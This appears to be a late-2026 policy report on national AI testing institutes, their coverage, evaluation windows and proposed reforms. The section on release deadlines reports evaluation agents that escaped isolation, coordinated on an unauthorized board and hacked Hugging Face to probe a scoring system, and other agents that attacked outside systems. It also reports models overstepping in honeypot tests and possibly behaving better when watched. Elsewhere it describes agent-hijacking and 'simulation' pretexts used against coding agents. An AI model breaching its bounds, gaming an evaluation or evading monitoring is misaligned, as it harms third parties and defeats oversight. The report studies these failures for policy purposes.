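Singapore and Japan do the most publicly visible testing, largely by leading the joint exercises described below. Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. In 2026 it published advice, which AISI summarizes, on testing a whole AI system rather than the model alone. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with customer records, search tools and filters, and any of these can fail. The advice covers realistic test environments and ways of measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. It also recommends scoring the results with a combination of fixed rules, AI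 models and people.

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within a public technology agency. That year it published guides on evaluating AI systems and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guides are more useful to companies that build products on existing models than to a team with three weeks to test a new one.

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within a government research institute for electronics. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks. The science ministry enforces it, so South Korea separates the evaluator from the regulator more clearly than the EU does.

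Canada puts more of its effort into research. In 2024, its government announced C$50 million over five years for the institute, and part of that money pays for outside researchers. The institute has also written in favor of evaluators being as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding weapons data, hacking tasks and details of jailbreaks.

France's INESIA, founded in January 2025, coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and a computer science research institute, instead of employing a large staff of its own. It relies on these bodies for testers, so its advice on testing with few resources fits its own circumstances.

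Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and set aside A$29.9 million for it. Australian researchers were already taking part in international exercises. Data61, part of the national science agency, contributed expertise to an exercise on different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

India announced its institute in January 2025. It uses a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office supports projects at universities and other research bodies on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection. This design can produce useful tools, but a network of university projects would struggle to examine a confidential model at short notice.

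These institutes have a limited role partly because most of the leading closed models belong to American companies. British testers have the same problem, but Canadian and Japanese testers have less to offer in return for access. Working on languages, guidance and open-weight models is a sensible use of a small budget because it requires no one's permission.

### China's filing system

China requires a check before release, though mainly of the content a model generates. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which includes most popular chatbots.

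TC260-003, a technical document from a national standards committee, set out the assessment in February 2024. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. Human reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

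China's standard is easy to apply because it is numerical, and the state can keep a service off the market, which no American or British tester can do. But a model that is excellent at breaking into networks could still pass the test, because the questions concentrate on harmful content. The rules apply to services for the Chinese public, so they may not cover a company that only publishes its model's weights for download.

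China has no single counterpart to the British institute. In February 2025 Chinese organizations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association abroad as the country's equivalent. The association is a coalition of universities and research bodies that gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it is not a government testing team. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research body, does test models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2025 it published results for Chinese and American models.

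### The international network

The institutes have had a network since November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same meeting, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a statement from the British science department, DSIT.

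The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on how to run an evaluation. They planned to work on testing agents next.

The network has no models or staff of its own comparable to a national institute's. Its most practical work has been three exercises in which several institutes ran similar tests and compared their findings.

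### What the joint exercises tested

The pilot exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. Teams tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. According to NIST, they recorded details such as limits on output length so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name.

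The exercise showed that small differences in method can change a score. Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same questions, but one cuts off each answer after 200 words and the other allows 1,000. If the model explains its reasoning before giving its answer, the first laboratory may mark many correct answers as wrong. A reader comparing the two scores would not know why they differed.

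The pilot's published findings focus on methods rather than the model's performance. This was reasonable because the model was already public and the institutes were trying to learn whether they could trust one another's numbers.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second joint testing exercise in Paris in February 2025 (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, French, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

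The models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, so a model that reliably refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. The institutes used both people and an AI model to judge the answers, and the AI judge was more reliable in some cases than in others. A team that automates this judging to save time therefore has to check the AI judge separately in each language.

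The third exercise, published in July 2025, looked at agents. It covered leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. So the office had some practical experience of testing a year before it could demand a model by law.

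Agents are harder to compare across laboratories because two teams can give the same agent different tools, time limits or numbers of attempts. The institutes again focused on method, and their results do not rank models or countries' testers. The network's 2026 guidance addresses the same problem.

The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States, although it remains a member of the network. So the country with most of the leading developers was missing from the practical work of making test results comparable, though CAISI has continued to test some models jointly with the British.

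None of the three exercises tested an unreleased frontier model under a deadline. They make it easier for one institute to rely on another's work later, but they have not yet given any member earlier access to a model.

### The institutes side by side

The table gives the latest dated figures. A dash marks a missing figure and does not mean that the institute keeps it secret.

| Institute | Legal power over developers | Budget | Staff | Access before release | Publication |
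|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (U.S.) | None | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | — | Voluntary, with five companies (May 2026) | Reports on Chinese models; reported halt to its model assessments since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | None | £66 million a year (June 2026); another £120 million announced October 2026, period unknown | More than 100 technical (June 2026) | Voluntary; none for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Detailed reports on selected models |
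| EU AI Office | Can require information, access and fixes, and can fine (since August 2, 2026) | — | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit (about June 2026) | Not routine; company's report due around launch | No formal evaluation of a named model known |
| Japan | None | — | — | — | Testing guides (2024); joint exercises (2025) |
| South Korea | None of its own; science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act (2026) | — | — | — | Joint exercises (2025) |
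| Singapore | None | — | — | — | Joint exercises (2025); advice on testing systems (2026) |
| Canada | None | C$50 million over five years (2024) | — | — | Joint exercises (2025); advice on disclosure (2026) |
| India | None | — | — | — | — |
| France (INESIA) | None | — | — | — | Joint exercises (2025); advice on priorities (2026) |
| Australia | None | A$29.9 million (2025) | — | — | Joint exercises (2025) |
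| China | State can require assessment and filing of public services (since August 2023) | — | — | Company's own assessment before public launch | Rules and test standards public |

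## Measuring whether testing keeps pace with releases

Four measures help show whether an institute's testing keeps pace with releases: coverage (the share of frontier models tested before release), the length of the evaluation window, the depth of the test, and timeliness (whether the result reached decision-makers before they decided). The institute's budget and legal powers don't show this.

An institute can do well on one measure at the expense of another. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 only a week after the model's release, but they called it preliminary and limited it to hacking.

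### The releases of 2026

Calculating coverage requires a list of releases. Epoch AI's table of model release dates shows twelve main releases by American developers in the first half of 2026. That count treats a model and its "Pro" version as one release. It leaves out small models such as GPT-5.4 mini, and also Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never made generally available.

| Month in 2026 | American releases, with the day where known |
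|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 (5), GPT-5.3 Codex (5), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19) |
| March | GPT-5.4 (5) |
| April | Muse Spark (8), Claude Opus 4.7 (16), Grok 4.3 Beta (17), GPT-5.5 (23) |
| May | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19), Claude Opus 4.8 (28) |
| June | Claude Fable 5 (9) |
| July | GPT-5.6 (9) |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), GPT-6 Astra (3), Claude Opus 5.5 (22), Gemini 3.8 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
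| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26), Muse Spark Open |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber (5), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-month) |

The rows from July onward are incomplete, so the safer estimate comes from the first half of the year, which had twelve releases, a pace of 24 a year.

In the same six months, the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek released another eleven main models. CAISI has published assessments of two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

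### Coverage

The easiest measure of coverage to calculate is the share of models whose developers had an agreement with CAISI on the release date. By this measure, coverage was nine of twelve models, or 75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 Beta came out before their developers signed in May, and Meta, which makes Muse Spark, had not signed at all. By September, coverage had reached seven of eight, with Meta again the exception.

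An agreement only makes a test possible, though. Fable 5 is the clearest case of government testing before release among the twelve models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the U.S. government and UK AISI had tested the model's safeguards before launch. For most of the others, neither institute appears to have published a dated statement that it tested the model before release. Confirmed coverage could therefore be as low as one in twelve, even if the institutes tested nearly all of the models.

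Outsiders are unlikely to narrow that range while CAISI's publishing halt lasts. They know even less about reviews under Executive Order 14409. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. Without a public definition of a covered model, outsiders cannot tell how many models the government should have tested, let alone how many it did test.

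Coverage is also a crude measure because it counts every release equally, even though some new models add much more risk than others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on November 5, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had already tested, but OpenAI trained it further to find and exploit software flaws. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, compared with 42.4% for Astra. An institute that tested only Astra would have missed this increase in capability.

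Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released four days later, is a weaker candidate for a full test. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that the model found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but that the two were roughly equal at finding vulnerabilities on the company's other evaluations. An institute that had tested Opus 5.5 thoroughly could probably manage with a short comparison of the two models. It would still have to run that comparison itself, or it would be relying on the developer's scores to decide which of the developer's models to examine.

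### The evaluation window

The length of a window depends on whether it ends at a model's limited preview or its general release. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for trusted partners on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) dates the general release to 13 days later, on July 9.

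If government testers had received working access on June 12, they would have had 14 days to test the model before its release to trusted partners, the endpoint used in the executive order, and 27 days before its public release.

Smaller gaps matter less, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra, which reached OpenAI's Business and Pro customers a day after the first announcement and Plus customers a few hours later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. Some models never have a general release, and for those the window has to end when the first outside organization gets access. An institute could avoid the confusion by publishing three dates for each model: first working access, first outside users and general release. So far, the only 2026 model whose window length is known is Mythos 5.1, for which UK AISI had zero days.

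### How many windows are open at once

A result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the average number of models that a government would have under review at the same time:

L = λ × W

Here λ is the number of releases per year, W is the length of each testing window in years, and L is the average number of windows open at once. With 24 releases a year and a 30-day window for each, L is 24 × 30/365, or about two, because 720 days of testing have to fit into a 365-day year.

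The law holds for any pattern of releases, so the same calculation works for other testing periods. The 14 days that some companies wanted would lower the average number of models in testing to 0.9, and the 90 days in the draft order would have raised it to 5.9. Testers also keep working on a model after its release if they have a report to finish. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the model's release. If every model took 30 days of testing and another 25 of analysis and writing, an institute would have an average of 3.6 models in progress.

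A small center might be able to handle a steady load of two models at a time, but releases come in clusters. If each of the twelve models from the first half of 2026 had received a full 30-day testing window, five windows would have been open on February 3 and none on March 6. By March 24, four would have been open, or five including Mythos Preview. A team can use a quiet week to repair its software or write new tasks, but it can't test models before they arrive.

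Some clustering would happen by chance. If companies chose their release dates independently and at random, and an average of two windows were open at a time, four or more would be open about 14% of the time, and none would be open about as often. Eight or more would be open only about 0.1% of the time, or roughly one day every two or three years.

Companies released eight models in September 2026: Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. If each had had a full 30-day testing window before release, all eight windows would have included September 1, because even the window for a release on September 30 opens on August 31. Release dates probably aren't independent, since a company has a reason to hurry when it expects a rival to launch.

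The eight models may not all have counted as covered frontier models. The order's threshold concerns hacking ability and is classified, so the number could have been anywhere from one or two to all eight. OpenAI says it submitted GPT-6 Astra. If only three models qualified, the month's workload for the NSA and its partners was heavy but manageable. However, CAISI's agreements are not limited to covered models, and the center may also have wanted to test some of the others for biological and chemical risks.

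A peak of eight models would overwhelm a small team. At 250 hours of transcript reading per model, as in the earlier worked example, eight models would need 2,000 hours, or about 12 people reading full time for a month. The order gives testers no power to make a developer wait, so an overloaded institute has to skip some models or test all of them less thoroughly. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell which it did.

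### Forty evaluations in twenty months

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since it signed its first agreements in August 2024. American developers were releasing main models at the same rate in early 2026, but this does not by itself show that CAISI tested nearly all of them.

The match is probably a coincidence, since NIST's total includes tests done after release and may count one model several times. If the center had separately evaluated each model's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, 24 evaluations a year would have covered only eight models, a third of the American releases.

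The rate also doesn't show whether tests were finished before release. A center that completed 24 evaluations a year, each a month after the model's release, would have the same rate as one that finished each test a week before. The rate may also have changed over time. CAISI might have done five evaluations in its first ten months and 35 in the next ten, in which case two a month would understate what it could do by 2026. A list of models with start and end dates for each test would answer most of these questions without revealing any findings.

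### Depth

The depth of testing is harder to quantify because it depends on what the testers were looking for. A broad benchmark such as DualChem is good for comparing models, but it can't reveal weaknesses its questions don't cover.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 went much deeper. According to OpenAI, the center had early access to the product, which lets a model operate a computer for its user, and used that access to learn how the system fitted together. It later attacked the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities. The testers at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because other protections would stop them.

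On further analysis, the team found it could get past those protections by combining the two flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions divert an agent from its task. The full attack worked about half the time. It would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported the two flaws as harmless.

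In a coverage count, that project and an afternoon's run of a standard benchmark would each be one test. At the least, an institute could report how many working days it spent on a model, which risks it examined and how much computing it used.

Institutes can't match the volume of testing that developers do, so they have to look for weaknesses where developers haven't. OpenAI says its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip. That is about 970 of those chips running nonstop for 30 days. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost just over $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget, for one kind of test on one family of models.

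### Whether the result arrived in time

Whether a test result is late depends on the decision it is needed for. The table lists some decisions made in 2026 and what government testers had found by the time of each one.

| Decision | Date | Government test | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Fable 5 | June 9 | U.S. government and UK AISI had tested its safeguards | Yes |
| Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 | CAISI had apparently tested Fable 5 days earlier | Apparently, but with little influence |
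| Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | June 30 | CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | July 9 | No published result from before the release | Unknown |
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights | Due by July 27 | Joint assessment published July 23 | Yes, by four days |
| Buyers choose whether to use DeepSeek V4 Pro | From April 24 | CAISI report published May 1 | For those who waited a week |

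The restrictions on Anthropic's models show why an early result isn't enough. CAISI's findings seem to have had more influence 18 days later, when the government lifted the restrictions.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also needed separate decisions, even though they share an underlying model. When the Commerce Department let some organizations use Mythos 5 again, two weeks after the order, its letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). A single score for the shared model would not have settled either decision, because the one on Mythos 5 was about which defenders to trust with a powerful model and the one on Fable 5 was about whether the public version's safeguards would hold.

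GPT-5.6 differs from the other cases because the government changed its release schedule. The 13 days between the preview and the general release gave testers more time, and OpenAI said it would keep testing and work closely with its partners in that period. The delay didn't depend on a finished test. If a government can persuade a company to stage its release, it has less need for a test result before the first customer gets access.

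A developer cannot recall an open model's weights after releasing them. The institutes' four days with Kimi K3 were useful only to people who could act on a preliminary result, and Moonshot had no obligation to do so.

### Tests and the models they measure

Institutes also have to keep their tests hard enough for the newest models. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of general ability. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each.

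The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but sometimes the new leading model came from the same company as the old one. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024 until OpenAI released o1.

Epoch also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In its table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Fable 5 scores 161.00, with uncertainty ranges of about 158 to 170 for both, so these scores don't show which is better. Epoch acknowledges that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes, but no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days.

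A 30-day test and a report 25 days later would together take more than seven weeks. By the time the public reads about a leading model, that model typically has less than four weeks left at the top. The report is still useful because people go on using older models.

Growth in hacking ability is a more direct problem for the institutes. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend. At that rate, a test whose hardest tasks are twice as long as today's best model can complete will be too easy in under five months, which is about how long the institute spent building Zero Energy. To last a year, a test would have to start with tasks almost six times as long as the best model could complete. Under the institute's earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months, the tasks would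 still have to be nearly three times as long.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has the same difficulty with software tasks. It measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it estimated that length to be at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the true figure could have been 20 hours or 60. This makes it hard for a government to tell whether a new model is slightly or much more capable than the last one.

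METR and Epoch AI have since built a harder benchmark, MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild real programs from scratch and can work alone for weeks. Some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the benchmark could still measure improvement.

A test that runs for weeks takes up much of a 30-day window. If one run lasts two weeks, testers have time for only one more after studying the model's failures and improving their tools. Running many copies in parallel doesn't shorten the wait. As models become able to work for longer, testers will need either longer windows or ways to predict results on long tasks from short ones. Those predictions will be least certain for the most capable models.

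### Whether release is the right deadline

All four measures so far focus on release, but in July 2026 agents caused harm without a release. During an internal cyber evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its August technical report.

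METR's investigation, also published in August, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

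*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. UK AISI's agents attacked real people's projects later in July, so government tests can cause the same kind of harm.

These attacks did not depend on customers having access to any model. Testing the finished product reveals little about how a company runs agents on its own network, who watches them, or how quickly anyone can stop them. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were involved, a monitoring failure that no one could have predicted from a hacking benchmark score.

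The incident led OpenAI to add an evaluation modeled on the attack, ExploitGym Honeypot, according to The Insider. It gives the model a chance to exploit a service outside its assignment. GPT-6 Cyber left that service alone in 99.93% of tests without special safety instructions and in all tests with them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The Insider says GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor overstepped in about 5% of tests. The improvement is large, but OpenAI worries that a model may recognize such a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

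Developers also make decisions during training, such as whether to pause or resume it. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after the Hugging Face attack and again in late September, after more incidents with agents. It resumed in October after strengthening its protections and cutting the models off from the internet. A government test could have informed the decision to resume, but a testing window defined by the launch date wouldn't have covered that period.

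The case for testing before release is still strong, because release multiplies the number of people who can misuse a model. If one person in a million would use a capable model for a serious attack, the expected number of attackers is close to zero among 5,000 employees but 100 among 100 million customers. Employees also work under contracts and on monitored systems, and their company can switch off an agent that misbehaves. Customers are much harder to monitor, and monitoring people who download an open-weight model is almost impossible.

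Attackers already take advantage of that. In August 2026, according to Mediasat, hackers got the agent in Cursor, a widely used coding tool, to attack seven companies by telling it that a break-in was only a simulation. Pre-release tests of a model's safeguards are meant to find this kind of trick.

The two dangers need different tests at different times. Safeguards against malicious customers matter most when customers get access to the model, and testing them requires something close to the final product. The behavior of AI agents inside the company matters from the day someone gives them tools and a network connection, and public lists of releases don't include that date.

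## Ways to close the gap

Government testers can run short of people, time, access, good tests or authority. None of the remedies under discussion in December 2026 supplies all five. Some also need the same people, because a tester stationed inside one company can't test another company's model at the same time.

### More money and a legal basis for CAISI

Congress could write CAISI into law and raise its $10 million budget. A statute would make the center harder for a future Commerce Secretary to abolish, and the money would pay for staff, computing and new tests.

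Representative Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363 has advanced the furthest of the bills. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the center at NIST, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. If 30% went to computing and each employee cost $210,000 a year, $20 million would pay for about 66 people.

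The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. That is far more than the $195,200 maximum in CAISI's 2025 advertisement, but less than the roughly $390,000 that new PhDs frequently receive at AI companies.

Two clauses would give the center more influence by including its director in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and by letting the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026, these clauses would have given CAISI a formal way to tell officials what it thought of Fable 5's safeguards. The center would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers, something the White House has not done for its own framework.

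But testing would remain voluntary, and the bill rules out any regulatory power. The center could not publish a company's information without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The director could publish evaluations, but a developer might argue that results from a model it supplied count as its own information. These protections should make companies more willing to share unreleased models, but they could also stop a regulator from using test results that revealed a serious danger.

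The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap on experts. In November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) described the legislation as providing $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, so the amount still seems unsettled.

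Obernolte hoped to pass the package before January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins and unfinished bills lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes three related bills. One of them, H.R. 8516, would also establish CAISI by law, according to the text on the website Bill Sponsor.

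| Bill | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Put CAISI into law | Approved by committee June 25; sponsor still seeking passage in late November |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | Require risk plans, incident reports and outside verification | Introduced July 23; under revision in November |
| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced July 23; in committee in late November |
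| H.R. 8516, American Leadership in AI Act | Put CAISI into law, among many other measures | Introduced April 27; no committee markup by late November |

Few of these bills would give testers access to a model whose developer refuses to share it. But the Congressional Research Service points to a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

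Passing the package may also require concessions on state AI laws. The June draft behind several of these bills would have overridden some of those laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

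In the same week that Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, according to the Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The request serves OpenAI's interests, because the order gives the central role to security officials who might delay its models, whereas CAISI is a familiar partner that can't block a release. The request may still be right, since Obernolte and Kratsios, who don't sell AI models, also want more resources for CAISI.

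The executive order relies on existing appropriations, the Congressional Research Service notes, so the agencies have new reviews to carry out with no new money. Better staffing can indirectly improve access to models, since the British institute's experience suggests that companies cooperate more readily with testers who find flaws they missed. But more money would not by itself make a company hand over a model or an official read the results. CAISI tested Fable 5 and still had little influence on the order against that model.

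### Research centers as assessors

The government could also bring in testers who already have security clearances. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors under the executive order. Universities or nonprofits run these centers. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a national security center at MITRE, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

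An outside assessor, working between developers and the agencies that decide which models count as covered, would provide a check that is missing when the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. The agencies would still make the final decision, as agencies do in FedRAMP, a federal program in which outside assessors examine the security of cloud services.

This would supply people and secure rooms faster than CAISI could recruit or build them. According to the proposal, another step would take time and money, but the cost would be manageable because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. The time may be harder to manage, because FedRAMP reviews have often taken months and the executive order allows at most 30 days. The assessors would therefore have to work alongside the government's testers rather than wait for them to finish.

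Independence is a bigger worry. The centers don't depend on developers for money, because their agreements restrict outside work, but they do depend on the Defense Department. The department includes the NSA, and a center might hesitate to tell the NSA's code-breakers that their threshold is wrong. A written second opinion would still make mistakes easier to catch, especially if officials outside the department also read it.

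An earlier proposal from the same organization would avoid that conflict. It calls for the Commerce Department to sponsor a new research center, the National AI Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the department's AI work requires. The laboratory's staff would not be federal employees, so it could offer higher salaries than CAISI. However, setting up a new laboratory would take much longer than contracting with an existing one.

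### Who chooses the auditor

Private auditors could supply still more testers, but someone has to choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

The paper compares this with the auditing of public companies, in which an independent board oversees the accounting firms. Its proposal goes further, because public companies still choose their own accountants. If the clearinghouse chose the auditor, one that wrote a harsh report would have less reason to fear losing its next job. Pooled fees would also help new firms enter the market.

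The proposal overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models. It is also opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline, and the audits would miss the company that most needs one. Government buyers and insurers could favor companies that take part, or Congress could make the fee compulsory.

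The White House has chosen a simpler arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, beginning with internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment. An internal team is supposed to check that the controls work and fix any problems.

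The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will implement its internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

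The accord's advantage is speed. If the companies meet the deadline, their auditors will be in place about three months after the signing, when Congress may still be debating its bills. But each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

A bipartisan House draft bill would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers would have to retain these organizations, which would report their audits to CAISI. ArcaMax reports that the audits would take place twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that did not comply. It adds that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, expressed concern about the audit requirements. CAISI would also need staff to license and supervise the auditors.

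| Proposal | Who approves the assessor | Who chooses it for a job | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not specified in the December milestones | Developer | Developer |
| House draft | CAISI | Developer | Developer |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Participating companies, through pooled fees |
| Federally funded research centers | Defense Department | Government | Government |

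Twice-yearly audits could not examine each new model in time, since Anthropic alone released five main models in the first half of 2026. The audits would mostly check how a company manages risk, including whether it follows its own rules, so someone would still have to test the models.

The companies may also write the rules for the auditors. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise and update its standards faster than Congress can amend a law. A government agency would need the power to reject weak standards, because otherwise the companies would decide how strictly to check themselves.

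### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Testers with access throughout training would no longer have to fit their work into the last few weeks before a release. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Amodei's call came after incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

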